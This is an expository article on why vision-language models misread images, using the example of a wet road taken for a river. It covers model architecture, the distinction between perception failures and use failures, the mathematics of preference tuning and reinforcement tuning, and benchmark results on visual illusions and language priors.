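# Limits of visual perception in vision-language models and what fine-tuning can change

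## How a vision-language model sees an image and how it is tuned

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text, usually a question, and produces text in reply. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read documents and operate software from screenshots, but the models make some mistakes that look odd to humans. For example, a VLM might look at a photograph of a country road winding between trees, wet enough to reflect the sky, and describe it as a river running through a forest. This example is invented, but testers have recorded real cases of VLMs confusing roads and water. The wrong answer alone doesn't show what caused the mistake. The numbers the model computes from the image may not have captured the faint white line down the middle of the road, or they may have captured it and the part of the model that writes the answer produced "river" anyway.

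### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this design for Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba.

The vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, usually a thousand or so, called visual features. The rest of the model receives only these features, not the pixels, so it cannot recover a detail that the features don't capture. Limited resolution can cause this loss, since a distant guardrail may cover less than a single patch. StepFun tries to limit the loss in its model STEP3-VL-10B by giving the encoder a 728-by-728-pixel view of the whole image along with several 504-by-504 crops, according to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026).

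Training can also cause an encoder to leave out details. Many encoders learn by contrastive training, which moves an image's representation towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment*). Training on a caption like "road through a forest" favours features that distinguish forests from beaches. It does little to preserve the texture of a wet surface unless a fair number of captions depend on it.

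The connector then converts the features into vectors of the size that the language model uses for words, often merging several patches into one. LLaVA, an early and much-studied open VLM, keeps all 576 patches. Qwen2.5-VL merges each two-by-two block into one, which leaves 144, and Idefics2 reduces the 576 to 64. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports these counts and tries to measure how much information the conversion loses. It compares each image's nearest neighbours before and after the connector and counts how many stay the same. About half did for LLaVA and Idefics2, while Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 90% of the neighbourhood ranking.

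A connector can rearrange the features a great deal and still improve them for some purpose. When Li and colleagues used the vectors to retrieve matching bird photographs, Qwen2.5-VL's recall within the top five results rose from 12% before the connector to 26% after it, while LLaVA's fell from 22% to 17%. Another of their tests is more relevant to the white line in the road because it examines individual patches. They trained a second network to reconstruct each patch's original features from the connector's output. On questions about photographs by blind and low-vision people, LLaVA was less accurate when the network reconstructed the patches containing the answer poorly. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear pattern. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a poor reconstruction may reflect the limits of their second network and not a loss in the connector.

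The last component is the language backbone, the language model that writes the answer. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarises the design of Qwen2.5-VL, in which the converted patches sit in the backbone's context as if they were words. The backbone then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the image, the question and the answer so far. In most current VLMs the image comes before the question, and each position can draw only on earlier positions. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vectors for the image patches therefore contain information from the image alone. A question about the road surface, for example, cannot change how the model processes the patches that show it. Later positions have to retrieve the evidence from whichever patch vectors contain it.

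They may fetch too little. The backbone has a language prior, which is what it expects to be true before it takes the image into account. For a long, shining, winding thing between trees, that prior strongly favours water. Shu and colleagues trace part of the problem to an "ability gap": developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately, the language model ends up much more capable, and the combined system relies on it too much.

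Newer models separate these three parts less clearly. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native multimodal pretraining as training a single model from scratch on mixed images and text, with image patches entering the same network as the words. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), from the Youtu Foundation Model Team, lists several recent variants. Kimi K3 has a vision encoder that learned from scratch by predicting the next token, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trains its encoder jointly with the rest of the model. The Youtu team use a pretrained encoder from Qwen3-VL but mix images into the training from the start. Removing the encoder altogether lowered accuracy in a comparison in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026). A model with an encoder trained from scratch averaged 44.4% on image questions, while an encoder-free version averaged 39.0%. The gap was widest in reading, with scores of 35.6% and 18.0%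 on questions about scanned documents.

### Three kinds of ambiguous image

"Ambiguous" covers several situations, and a model that answers "river" has made a different mistake in each.

Some images are ambiguous to any observer. For example, a photograph taken at dusk might show a dark, glossy band between trees that could be a road or a river, with no markings, vehicles or indication of scale. *HumblePRM* (2026), a paper on training VLMs to abstain, works with images of this type. It requires each image to have two or more plausible readings that call for different responses, one of them unsafe, and to remain ambiguous without the user's question. For the dusk photograph, the right answer is that the image does not show whether the band is a road or a river. A model that answers "river" claims more than the image supports, even if the band turns out to be a river.

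Other images are ambiguous only at a glance, and a careful person can resolve them from small cues. In the wet road image, for example, lane markings show through the reflections, a guardrail follows the outer bend, and the surface lacks the ripples of moving water. "I cannot tell" is also a wrong answer for such images, though a less serious error than misidentifying the scene.

Other images are clear but contradict expectation, such as one of a car towing a boat on a bright blue road in full daylight. This image is difficult only because blue surfaces and boats usually go with water.

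Which of these groups an image belongs to depends on what reaches the encoder. A person may easily answer a question about a photograph at full size that nobody could answer after the software has shrunk it to fit, and anyone who labels test images from the originals will miss this. The question can also be ambiguous even when the picture is clear. In the study behind *IRIS* (2026), two participants asked about "a mug" in an image containing two mugs, and the remedy there is to find out which mug they meant.

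### Perception failure and use failure

When an image contains the information needed to answer a question, a model can still make two kinds of error. In a perception failure, the visual features lack the distinction the model needs. For example, the encoder's output may not distinguish a wet road from a river. In a use failure, the visual features contain the distinction, but the connector or the backbone does not carry it through to the answer. Errors on images that no observer could interpret belong to neither category, because the pixels do not contain the distinction.

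In *P2-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (ICLR 2026) similarly distinguish "Perception" failures from "Perceptual Processing" failures. They attribute Perception failures to the limits of the encoder or to knowledge the model never gained in pretraining. In a Perceptual Processing failure, the model has captured the key evidence but goes wrong afterwards. They give two signs of this second kind of failure. LLaVA-1.5-7B sometimes attends to the right object and still answers wrongly, for instance about the colour of painted lettering. It also changes a correct answer to a wrong one when the researchers add noise too faint for a person to notice.

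Both signs are weaker evidence than they appear. An attention map shows where a model draws information from, but not what information was available there. Attention could be focused on the white line while the features at that spot encode only a grey smudge. Noise alters the image before the encoder processes it, so it may damage the features themselves, and the resulting error would then be a perception failure.

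Veikherman and colleagues make nearly the same division, between "visual-representation failure" and "visual-utilization failure". Their example is a model that calls a red traffic light green. They argue that we can't tell from the answer alone which failure occurred, yet the first calls for a better encoder and the second for better use of what the encoder already supplies. However, they examine the image vectors inside the language backbone, after the connector, so they treat a detail that the connector destroyed as a representation failure. Under the definition above, it is a use failure, because the encoder had supplied the detail. Percentages from studies that draw the line in different places are therefore not directly comparable.

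If a wrong answer does not reveal its cause, sorting errors by their wording will not work well. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, label wrong sentences as either image recognition errors or language comprehension errors. GPT-4V had only the image, the question and the text, with no information from inside the model that made the mistake. Its labels may well help with training, but they do not establish what caused each error. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) took a more promising approach in *Response Wide Shut?*. They trained probes, small classifiers that test what information a set of internal numbers contains, on the output of the encoder, the connector and the backbone, and compared the results with the model's answers.

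### The training stages

Developers build a VLM in stages, and the stages differ in what they reward and in which parts of the model they can change. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives the general recipe as encoder pretraining, alignment of the connector, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. With preference tuning as a stage of its own, the usual pattern is this:

| Stage | Training material | Parts usually updated |
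|---|---|---|
| Encoder pretraining | Images with captions | Vision encoder |
| Image-text training | Captions, illustrated documents, questions with answers | Connector first, then often all three parts |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Good answers to imitate | Often all three; many experiments freeze the encoder |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | Mainly the language backbone, sometimes the connector |
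| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | The model's own answers, scored by a check | Often the language backbone alone |

After contrastive pretraining of the encoder, image-text training joins the parts. The Qwen team first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, then unfroze everything and trained on roughly two trillion more. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same order for LFM2-VL, with a smaller learning rate for the encoder when all parts are trained, but reports that the data schedule made the connector-only stage unnecessary. StepFun skipped that stage and trained all of STEP3-VL-10B at once. The *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage that reverses the common arrangement, keeping the language model fixed while the encoder and connector are trained.

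In *InternVL3.5*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) update all parameters together at this stage but compute the training error on text tokens only. The encoder therefore learns a visual distinction only when it helps to predict some word. This matters for the wet road because, if the training text rarely depends on the difference between wet tarmac and still water, the encoder has little to learn it from.

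In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given answers token by token. As *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, the objective raises the likelihood of every target answer whatever its quality, so developers filter the answers first. If a training photograph of a wet road comes with the answer "river", the model learns to answer "river". Developers differ on whether to train the vision encoder at this stage. The ZAYA1-VL paper describes instruction tuning of all parameters as the norm, while the experiments in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) keep the encoder frozen and train the connector and language model on 665,000 examples. SFT can also leave a model with bad habits. The Qwen team reports that its model acquired "strong but flawed knowledge priors" in SFT, and it removes these with later reinforcement learning on tasks such as counter-intuitive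 counting and difficult clock faces.

**Preference tuning.** Each training example contains two answers to the same question about the same image, with one marked as better. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. It measures both changes in likelihood against the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference tuning, and penalises the model for straying far from that reference. Much of DPO's appeal is that it needs no separate reward model.

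Suppose the better answer is "a wet road with a guardrail" and the worse one is "a river". The model can widen the gap between them by making more use of the features that correspond to the guardrail, or by writing "road" more often whatever the picture shows. DPO rewards both. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues criticise the usual preference pairs, which differ only in their text, as "vision-agnostic". Yang and colleagues report that VLMs tend to ignore the image during this kind of optimisation. Both groups also alter the image, so that the training signal depends on its content.

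In **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, and a program or another model checks each one against a known solution. In the version Wang and colleagues use, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are "road", which is correct and scores 1, and the other six are "river", which scores 0. The average is 0.25, so training makes "road" more likely because it scored 0.75 above the average, and "river" less likely because it scored 0.25 below. The method also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers are "river", every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that example.

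Developers select their questions accordingly. The Qwen team discards image questions that an early version of its strongest model got wrong in all 16 attempts, and StepFun keeps only those that its model gets right in some but not all of 24 attempts. This filtering makes training efficient, but before training begins it also removes the questions a model always fails, which probably include many of the perception failures.

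Checking only the final answer has the same weakness as DPO, because a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a careful reading of the image. StepFun partly address this with a checking model that penalises correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, and they score pointing and locating tasks by how close the trained model's coordinates are to the true ones. The order of the last two stages also varies. Wang and colleagues put a preference stage, which includes DPO, before reinforcement learning, while StepFun ran 600 rounds of RLVR and then 300 rounds on human preferences, using a reward model instead of DPO.

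StepFun updated only the language backbone in all of this reinforcement learning, keeping the encoder frozen. *ASTERISM* (2026) froze both the encoder and the connector in its reinforcement learning runs on three open models. With a frozen encoder, the photograph of the wet road yields exactly the same visual features after tuning as before. If those features include the white line, tuning may teach the model to use them. If they don't, tuning might still change the answer, perhaps to a different guess or an admission that the model cannot tell, but it cannot add the missing information. For any such error, the evidence has to show whether the model failed to perceive the detail or failed to use it, and whether later training can repair the error.

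## What theory says preference tuning can and cannot add

Two theoretical arguments suggest limits on what preference tuning can do for a model that mistakes a wet road for a river. The first is that training the language side cannot restore information missing from the visual features. This argument is sound, but it rules out less than it seems to. The second is that tuning cannot teach the model to answer "road" if the reference model almost never gives that answer. This argument fails as its proponents state it, although DPO does have trouble learning unlikely answers, for a related reason.

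### The ceiling set by the features

Scene, image, features and answer form a chain. Because the answer depends on the scene only through the features, the data processing inequality applies:

$$I(\text{scene};\ \text{answer}) \;\le\; I(\text{scene};\ \text{features}) \;\le\; I(\text{scene};\ \text{image})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The backbone can combine the features, rearrange them or ignore them, but it cannot add information about the scene. The question doesn't add any either, unless its wording reveals something about the scene, as "Which river is this?" reveals that there is a river.

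The data processing inequality limits information but does not by itself limit accuracy. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves the corresponding limit on accuracy for an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities and always picks the likelier of two classes. Such a classifier makes at least as many errors when it works from processed data as when it works from the original data.

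Suppose 100 photographs give the same features, and 70 of them show rivers and 30 show roads. The backbone receives the same input for every photograph, so its probability $p$ of answering "river" is always the same. Its expected accuracy is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$. A model that always answers "river" therefore scores 70%, and tuning the language side cannot raise that score. A model that answers "river" 70% of the time, to match the true proportions, scores only 58%, so tuning could still improve its accuracy by 12 points.

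Tuning can still change the answers without raising the ceiling. If the preference pairs come mostly from misread roads, with "road" marked as better, training can push $p$ to zero. The model then gets all 30 roads right and all 70 rivers wrong. A test containing only misread roads would show accuracy rising from 0% to 100%, even though the model can't distinguish roads from rivers any better than before. Any test of such a repair therefore needs to include real rivers.

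If the connector is frozen, its output, rather than the encoder's, limits what preference tuning can recover. If the connector loses the information about the white line in the wet road, tuning the backbone alone cannot repair the error, even though the encoder captured the line.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRL*, extend the argument to the text a model writes before its answer. They train a model to describe the image, then reason, then answer, and they argue "by analogy" that the answer can hold no more information about the image than the description does. This is only an analogy, because the backbone can still draw directly on the image patches in its context when it writes the answer. Their measurements do fit the claim as a tendency. They scored each description by how much the image reduced the model's uncertainty about its words. Across the benchmarks they tested, the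 correlation between this score and accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, and on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 32% in the lowest-scoring group to 80% in the highest. The score measures how strongly a description depends on the image, not whether it is correct, so a model that reads every glossy road as a river could still score well.

### How often the ceiling matters

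The 70% limit assumes that the encoder is frozen and the features are identical. If training changes the encoder, as in experiments discussed later, the limit depends instead on the information in the pixels. Even a frozen encoder produces new features if the software sends it an enlarged crop of the road.

Identical features are the bigger assumption. Two different photographs will almost always differ somewhere in their features, so what matters is whether roads differ from rivers consistently enough for a model to learn the difference. Turgeman and Tirer work this out for a simple case. They treat the two classes as overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions and let $S$ measure how far apart the clouds lie relative to their spread. Their classifier estimates the centre of each cloud from $N$ labelled examples per class and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. Its error rate is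 approximately

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)+\frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. Take $d = 1000$, roughly the length of one patch's feature list, and $S = 1$. With 10 examples per class the classifier is right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin. With 100 examples it reaches 66%, and with 1,000 it reaches 79%. The features are the same throughout. However many examples it gets, it cannot pass 84%, which is the ceiling for those features.

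So a small difference in the features can still be useful. If wet roads all shift the features slightly in the same direction, and little else does, a model can learn to detect the shift from enough examples. Turgeman and Tirer also prove that, for any finite number of examples, some processing step improves this classifier. Their step keeps the direction that separates the classes and discards some of the others. This may partly explain why a connector can lose information and still help, as Qwen2.5-VL's connector did with the bird photographs.

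Similar features can be misleading in real encoders. CLIP, the contrastively trained encoder in LLaVA, summarises each image in a single vector. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for "CLIP-blind" pairs, which are images whose CLIP vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means the same direction) but whose vectors from another encoder, DINOv2, have a similarity below 0.6. A model built on CLIP does not necessarily confuse such images.

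*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) found otherwise when it compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the same encoder with the same frozen weights, at matching images to captions. The test items come in pairs, and a pair counts as correct only if the model gets both items right, so guessing scores 25%. On MMVP, a benchmark built from CLIP-blind pairs, CLIP scored 14.0% and LLaVA 36.0%. On one set of photographs that differ only in whether an object is to the left or right of another, CLIP scored 1.9% and LLaVA 93.2%.

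Much of the difference comes from which features each model uses. CLIP compares only its summary vector with the caption, whereas LLaVA's backbone receives all 576 patch vectors. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA on the summary vector alone, it scored 8.7% on left/right, while a comparable version with the patches scored 68.9%. CLIP still scored only 1.0% after fine-tuning on LLaVA's data with extra captions that swapped left and right. The 0.95 similarity is therefore weak evidence about what the patches contain. LLaVA still failed on 64% of the MMVP pairs, and it is unclear from these scores how many of those failures come from missing features.

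A failed attempt to extract a detail is also weak evidence that the detail is missing. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports results from probes on 14 frozen encoders, using features averaged over the image. Where the probes did no better than probes trained on shuffled answers, the paper concludes only that they recovered little, "not necessarily absent information". Averaging could easily hide a white line covering three of several hundred patches.

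The language side of a model can take a long time to learn to use a frozen encoder's features. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) describes a model with a frozen encoder learning to read images of text. The paper's measure of how much the layout of the image helps the model predict the answer rose gradually from 0.10 to 0.70 during training. The encoder's features stayed the same throughout, and the connector and backbone needed the data to learn to use them.

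### What the reference model allows

The argument from the reference model has nothing to do with pixels. It concerns the penalty for straying, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took over from earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Write $x$ for the image and question together, $y$ for an answer, $\pi$ for the tuned model's probabilities and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's. The aim is to find the $\pi$ that maximises

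$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward $r$ measures how good an answer is. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the tuned model's own answers, and it grows as the tuned model favours answers that the reference model found unlikely. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of doing so; 0.1 is a common choice. The problem has an exact solution:

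$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, then divides by $Z$ so that the results add up to one.

Computing $Z$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless for text. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by turning the solution around to express the reward in terms of the probabilities. They also assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in reward, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Since $Z$ is the same for both answers, it cancels. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, this leaves the DPO loss:

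$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $g(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the amount by which tuning has raised an answer's log-probability.

In their paper on OPA-DPO, a preference-tuning method for VLMs, Yang and colleagues infer that a model tuned with the KL penalty can "never" learn a preferred answer to which the reference model gives near-zero probability. Their Fact 1 considers an answer that the tuned model gives with some positive probability while the reference model's probability for it approaches zero. The ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ then grows without limit, and so does the KL divergence.

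But the step from "approaches zero" to "near zero" fails, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio, and logarithms grow slowly. Dividing the exact solution for one answer by the solution for another gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{road})}{\pi^*(\text{river})}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{road})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{river})}+\frac{r(\text{road})-r(\text{river})}{\beta}$$

Suppose "road" and "river" are the only two answers and the reference model gives "road" a probability of 2%. The odds against "road" are 49 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 49 is about 3.9, so raising "road" to 50% at $\beta = 0.1$ takes a reward gap of about 0.39. If the reference model gives "road" a probability of one in a million, the logarithm of the odds is 13.8 and the required gap is about 1.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose "road" over "river" about 60% of the time when the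 gap is 0.39 and about 80% of the time when it is 1.4. Both rates are modest for a photograph with a visible lane marking.

When every annotator agrees, the penalty does not restrain the model, which is the opposite of the problem in Fact 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if people always prefer one of two answers, the Bradley-Terry model can fit their preferences only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal model then gives the rejected answer zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. They present this as a defect of DPO, since a small dataset often contains just one judgment per pair and so looks unanimous.

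Fact 1 holds for a probability of exactly zero, but a language model computes its probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a nonzero probability. "Near zero" is also hard to define for long answers. Yang and colleagues call an answer "on-policy" if its reference probability exceeds a small threshold. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a 50% chance has a total probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$, so almost any threshold excludes it, even if the model wrote it. The relevant measure is the gap in probability between the preferred answer and its rivals, which can be large for text that another model wrote in its own style. If the preferred answer starts out less likely than a rival by a factor of $e^{100}$, making them equally likely takes a reward gap of 10, which corresponds to about one dissenting judgment in 22,000.

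Yang and colleagues add that the problem arises only with DPO, because online reinforcement learning trains on answers the model has just produced. But the same penalty appears in both objectives, and online reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model tries. If "road" has a 2% probability, eight attempts include it at least once about 15% of the time, but at one in a million they almost never do. DPO at least includes the answer in its training data. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash?* that after reinforcement learning, language models lost verified solutions to more questions than they gained, at the sampling budgets used.

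### Why DPO stalls anyway

If the optimum is within reach, the remaining suspect is the route to it. Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to

$$\sigma(-\beta M),\qquad M=g(y_w)-g(y_l)$$

$M$ is how much the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen relative to that of the rejected one since tuning began, in nats (natural-log units). At the start, $M = 0$ and the weight is 0.5. The weight shrinks as $M$ grows, even if the preferred answer is still far less likely than the rejected one. The table shows this for $\beta = 0.1$. Its last column assumes that the whole gain comes from a rise in the preferred answer's log-probability, spread evenly over 100 tokens.

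| Ground gained (nats) | Update weight | Change in each token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | none |
| 10 | 0.27 | × 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.12 | × 1.22 |
| 29 | 0.05 | × 1.34 |
| 50 | 0.007 | × 1.65 |

A gain of 29 nats makes the preferred answer about four trillion times more likely relative to the rejected one, but the factor per token is only 1.34. If the word "road" had a 2% chance at the point where the model had to choose, the model will still write "river", because the chance of "road" rises only to 2.7%.

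The problem here comes from long answers. When the whole answer is a single word and "road" starts at 2%, it becomes as likely as "river" after a gain of 3.9 nats, and the update weight is still 0.40. If "road" starts at one in a million, the weight is 0.20 when the two words become equally likely. But in a 100-token description, the model can gain the 29 nats by learning the preferred answer's phrasing and punctuation, since the loss depends only on the total over all tokens. The pair then has little influence left, although the probability of the crucial word has hardly changed.

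Yang and colleagues give a version of this explanation. They start the weight at 0.5 and argue that a single update raises the probability of an unlikely preferred answer so much relative to the reference model that the weight collapses. The weight does fall, but how many updates it takes to collapse depends on the learning rate. In *P2-DPO*, Zhang and colleagues make an earlier mistake. They note that the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the preferred answer has the reference probability in its denominator, and conclude that as this probability goes to zero, the log-ratio becomes infinite and the weight vanishes. But the tuned model starts as a copy of the reference model, so the numerator is equally small, the log-ratio is zero, and the weight starts at 0.5.

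*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) correctly describes $M$ as starting near zero, even when the reference probability is tiny, and the weight as fading later, as the model moves away from its reference. Its remedy is therefore to train in three stages, making each newly tuned model the reference for the next stage. The weight returns to 0.5 each time, so at $\beta = 0.1$ three stages allow about 88 nats of gain before the weight has fallen to 0.05 for the third time. The drawback is that nothing then penalises the model's total distance from where it began.

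DPO's loss can look excellent while all this goes on. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, describe a region in which the tuned model has improved on the reference and still prefers the rejected answer. Suppose the preferred answer starts 100 nats behind. After a gain of 29 nats the loss has fallen by 93%, from 0.69 to 0.05, and the preferred answer is still 71 nats behind. (The paper also has the weight starting small when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, which is the same slip as in *P2-DPO*.)

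Preference tuning may widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers mainly by making the rejected one less likely. Suppose a model answers "river" 90% of the time, "canal" 8% and "road" 2%, and a training pair marks "road" as better than "canal". The model can satisfy this preference by cutting the probability of "canal" a hundredfold. "Road" is then 25 times as likely as "canal", but the freed probability goes to the other answers in proportion to what they already had, so "river" rises to nearly 98% while "road" stays near 2%.

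*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes this "squeezing effect" in VLMs, in which pushing down answers that are already unlikely moves probability towards whichever answer dominates. It argues that DPO's shrinking weight doesn't prevent this, because a weight between 0.01 and 0.2 can still do harm. In a real network, where all answers share the same parameters, the preferred answer can lose probability too. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore warns that a large margin between the preferred and rejected answers can mislead. Probability can also end up on answers that appear in no training pair. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports a toy task with four possible answers to each prompt, two of them absent from the training pairs, in which DPO failed to suppress some of the absent answers.

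The wrong answer in a pair should therefore be one the model would give, such as "river" for the wet road, rather than an invented one. The preferred answer also should not start out too much less likely than the wrong one, and an ordinary round of supervised fine-tuning can prevent that. Yang and colleagues fine-tune the model on the corrected answers before DPO and use the result as the reference model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar preparatory step that makes the rejected answers more likely before DPO, which reduces the squeezing.

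### Seeing and saying

The features limit what the model can distinguish, while the reference model affects which answers it is likely to give, and removing one obstacle does not remove the other. Suppose the model answers "road" to 2% of the 100 photographs with identical features. The reference model does not prevent DPO from raising that to 98%, but accuracy would then fall from 69% to 31%.

DPO does better with honest labels, but it can make the model overconfident. Suppose annotators look at the photographs and always mark the true answer as better, so that "river" wins 70 comparisons and "road" wins 30. The model cannot tell the photographs apart, so it can only fit the overall proportion, and the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta M)=0.7$. At $\beta = 0.1$, that means a shift of about 8.5 nats towards "river", so a model that began undecided ends up favouring "river" by nearly 5,000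 to 1. It reaches the 70% accuracy ceiling, but it answers "river" with near-certainty even though it is wrong on 30% of the photographs. Declining to answer might serve the user better.

Suppose the features clearly encode the white line and the reference model outputs "road" once in a million tries. The features don't limit performance here, and the reward gap needed is only 1.4. DPO may still fail if the preferred answers are long and in an unfamiliar style, because the update weight can fall to near zero before the probability of "road" has changed. A failed round of preference tuning is therefore poor evidence that the model could not see the road.

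## Tests of answers on ambiguous images and real scenes

Most evidence about how models misread images comes from tests that show a model a picture, ask a question and score the answer. Researchers can't tell from a wrong answer alone what caused it, but they can narrow down the cause without looking inside the model, for example by removing the picture or changing the question.

### Images that contradict expectation

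*Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents VIA-Bench, a set of 1,004 multiple-choice questions about visual illusions and odd images. One image shows a hand with six fingers, which models often describe as having five. The wrong options include answers someone might give out of habit, and every question also offers "Not Sure", which is never correct. People averaged 93.3%. The best of more than 20 models, Google's Gemini-3-pro, averaged 69.2%, and OpenAI's o3 averaged 60.2%.

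Hou and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo on the questions without the images. The table compares its accuracy with that of Gemini-3-pro and people, both tested with the images.

| Type of image | Random guessing | GPT-4-Turbo, no image | Gemini-3-pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 28% | 3% | 44% | 87% |
| Colour illusions | 28% | 26% | 55% | 86% |
| General visual illusions | 33% | 25% | 65% | 91% |
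| Gestalt illusions (grouping and completing shapes) | 23% | 35% | 82% | 97% |
| Geometric and spatial illusions | 30% | 61% | 86% | 99% |
| Motion illusions | 33% | 88% | 85% | 100% |

On motion illusions, the model with no image scored slightly higher than Gemini-3-pro did with one. These illusions are presumably still pictures that seem to move, so a model can score well by assuming that pictures are still. On the same questions, two open models from the InternVL3.5 family scored 83% (8 billion parameters) and 4% (38 billion parameters). The two probably settled on opposite answers to a set of very similar questions, since the larger model is unlikely to see so much worse.

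On the anomaly questions, by contrast, GPT-4-Turbo scored far below random guessing without the image, as one would expect if the wrong options nearly always include the answer that the text suggests. A model needs the picture to answer these questions correctly, and Gemini-3-pro did so on 44% of them, half the human rate. Excluding the motion and geometric illusions, where the text reveals the most about the answer, widens the average gap between Gemini-3-pro and people from 24 points to 29.

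Some of the remaining gap comes from the scoring. Hou and colleagues graded every answer twice, once with a program that looks for the chosen option and once with a language model as judge, and averaged the results. On the motion illusions, Gemini-3-pro scored 70% with the program and 99% with the judge. Across all six categories, it scored 65% and 74% respectively.

ViLP, an older benchmark, gives no answer options, so a model cannot find the answer by elimination. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, wrote 300 questions, each with three generated images and three different correct answers. Each question begins with a fact that suggests the usual answer, so a model can give that answer without using the image. In one question, the model is told that a soccer ball is typically a sphere, then asked for the shape of the large ball in the image, which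 is a sphere in one image, a cube in another and a ring in the third. The model must reply with a single word, and the scoring accepts synonyms and plurals. People scored 98%, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, scored 66.17%.

GPT-4o is long out of date, and the closest comparison for newer models is ViSiP-Bench, an October 2026 benchmark with a similar purpose. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe its 4,500 four-option questions about rare but possible scenes in *Seeing is Believing*. In one example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what he had written, most of the leading models they tested answered 114. The researchers first ask each model the question without the image. If the model answers correctly, they drop the question for that model. Otherwise, they add the image and ask again.

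GPT-5.5 answered 69.9% of the remaining questions correctly, Gemini-3-flash 68.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 65.9%. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.3%. These figures are not directly comparable with ViLP's, because the questions and format differ, but they suggest that models newer than GPT-4o still have the problem.

Ma and colleagues also counted how often a model kept the answer it had given without the image. GPT-5.5 did so on 26.0% of the questions, and it was wrong on 30.1%, so about 87% of its errors repeated its answer from before it saw the image. If errors fell at random among the three wrong options, that share would be 33%. Across the 24 models they tested, the actual share ranged from 81% to 95%.

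This is strong evidence that the language prior supplies the wrong answers. It is weaker evidence of use failure, because a model whose features lack the necessary detail can only answer from its prior. In the earlier example of 100 photographs with identical features, the most accurate policy was to answer "river" every time. A model following that policy would misread every road, and each wrong answer would match the one it gives without an image.

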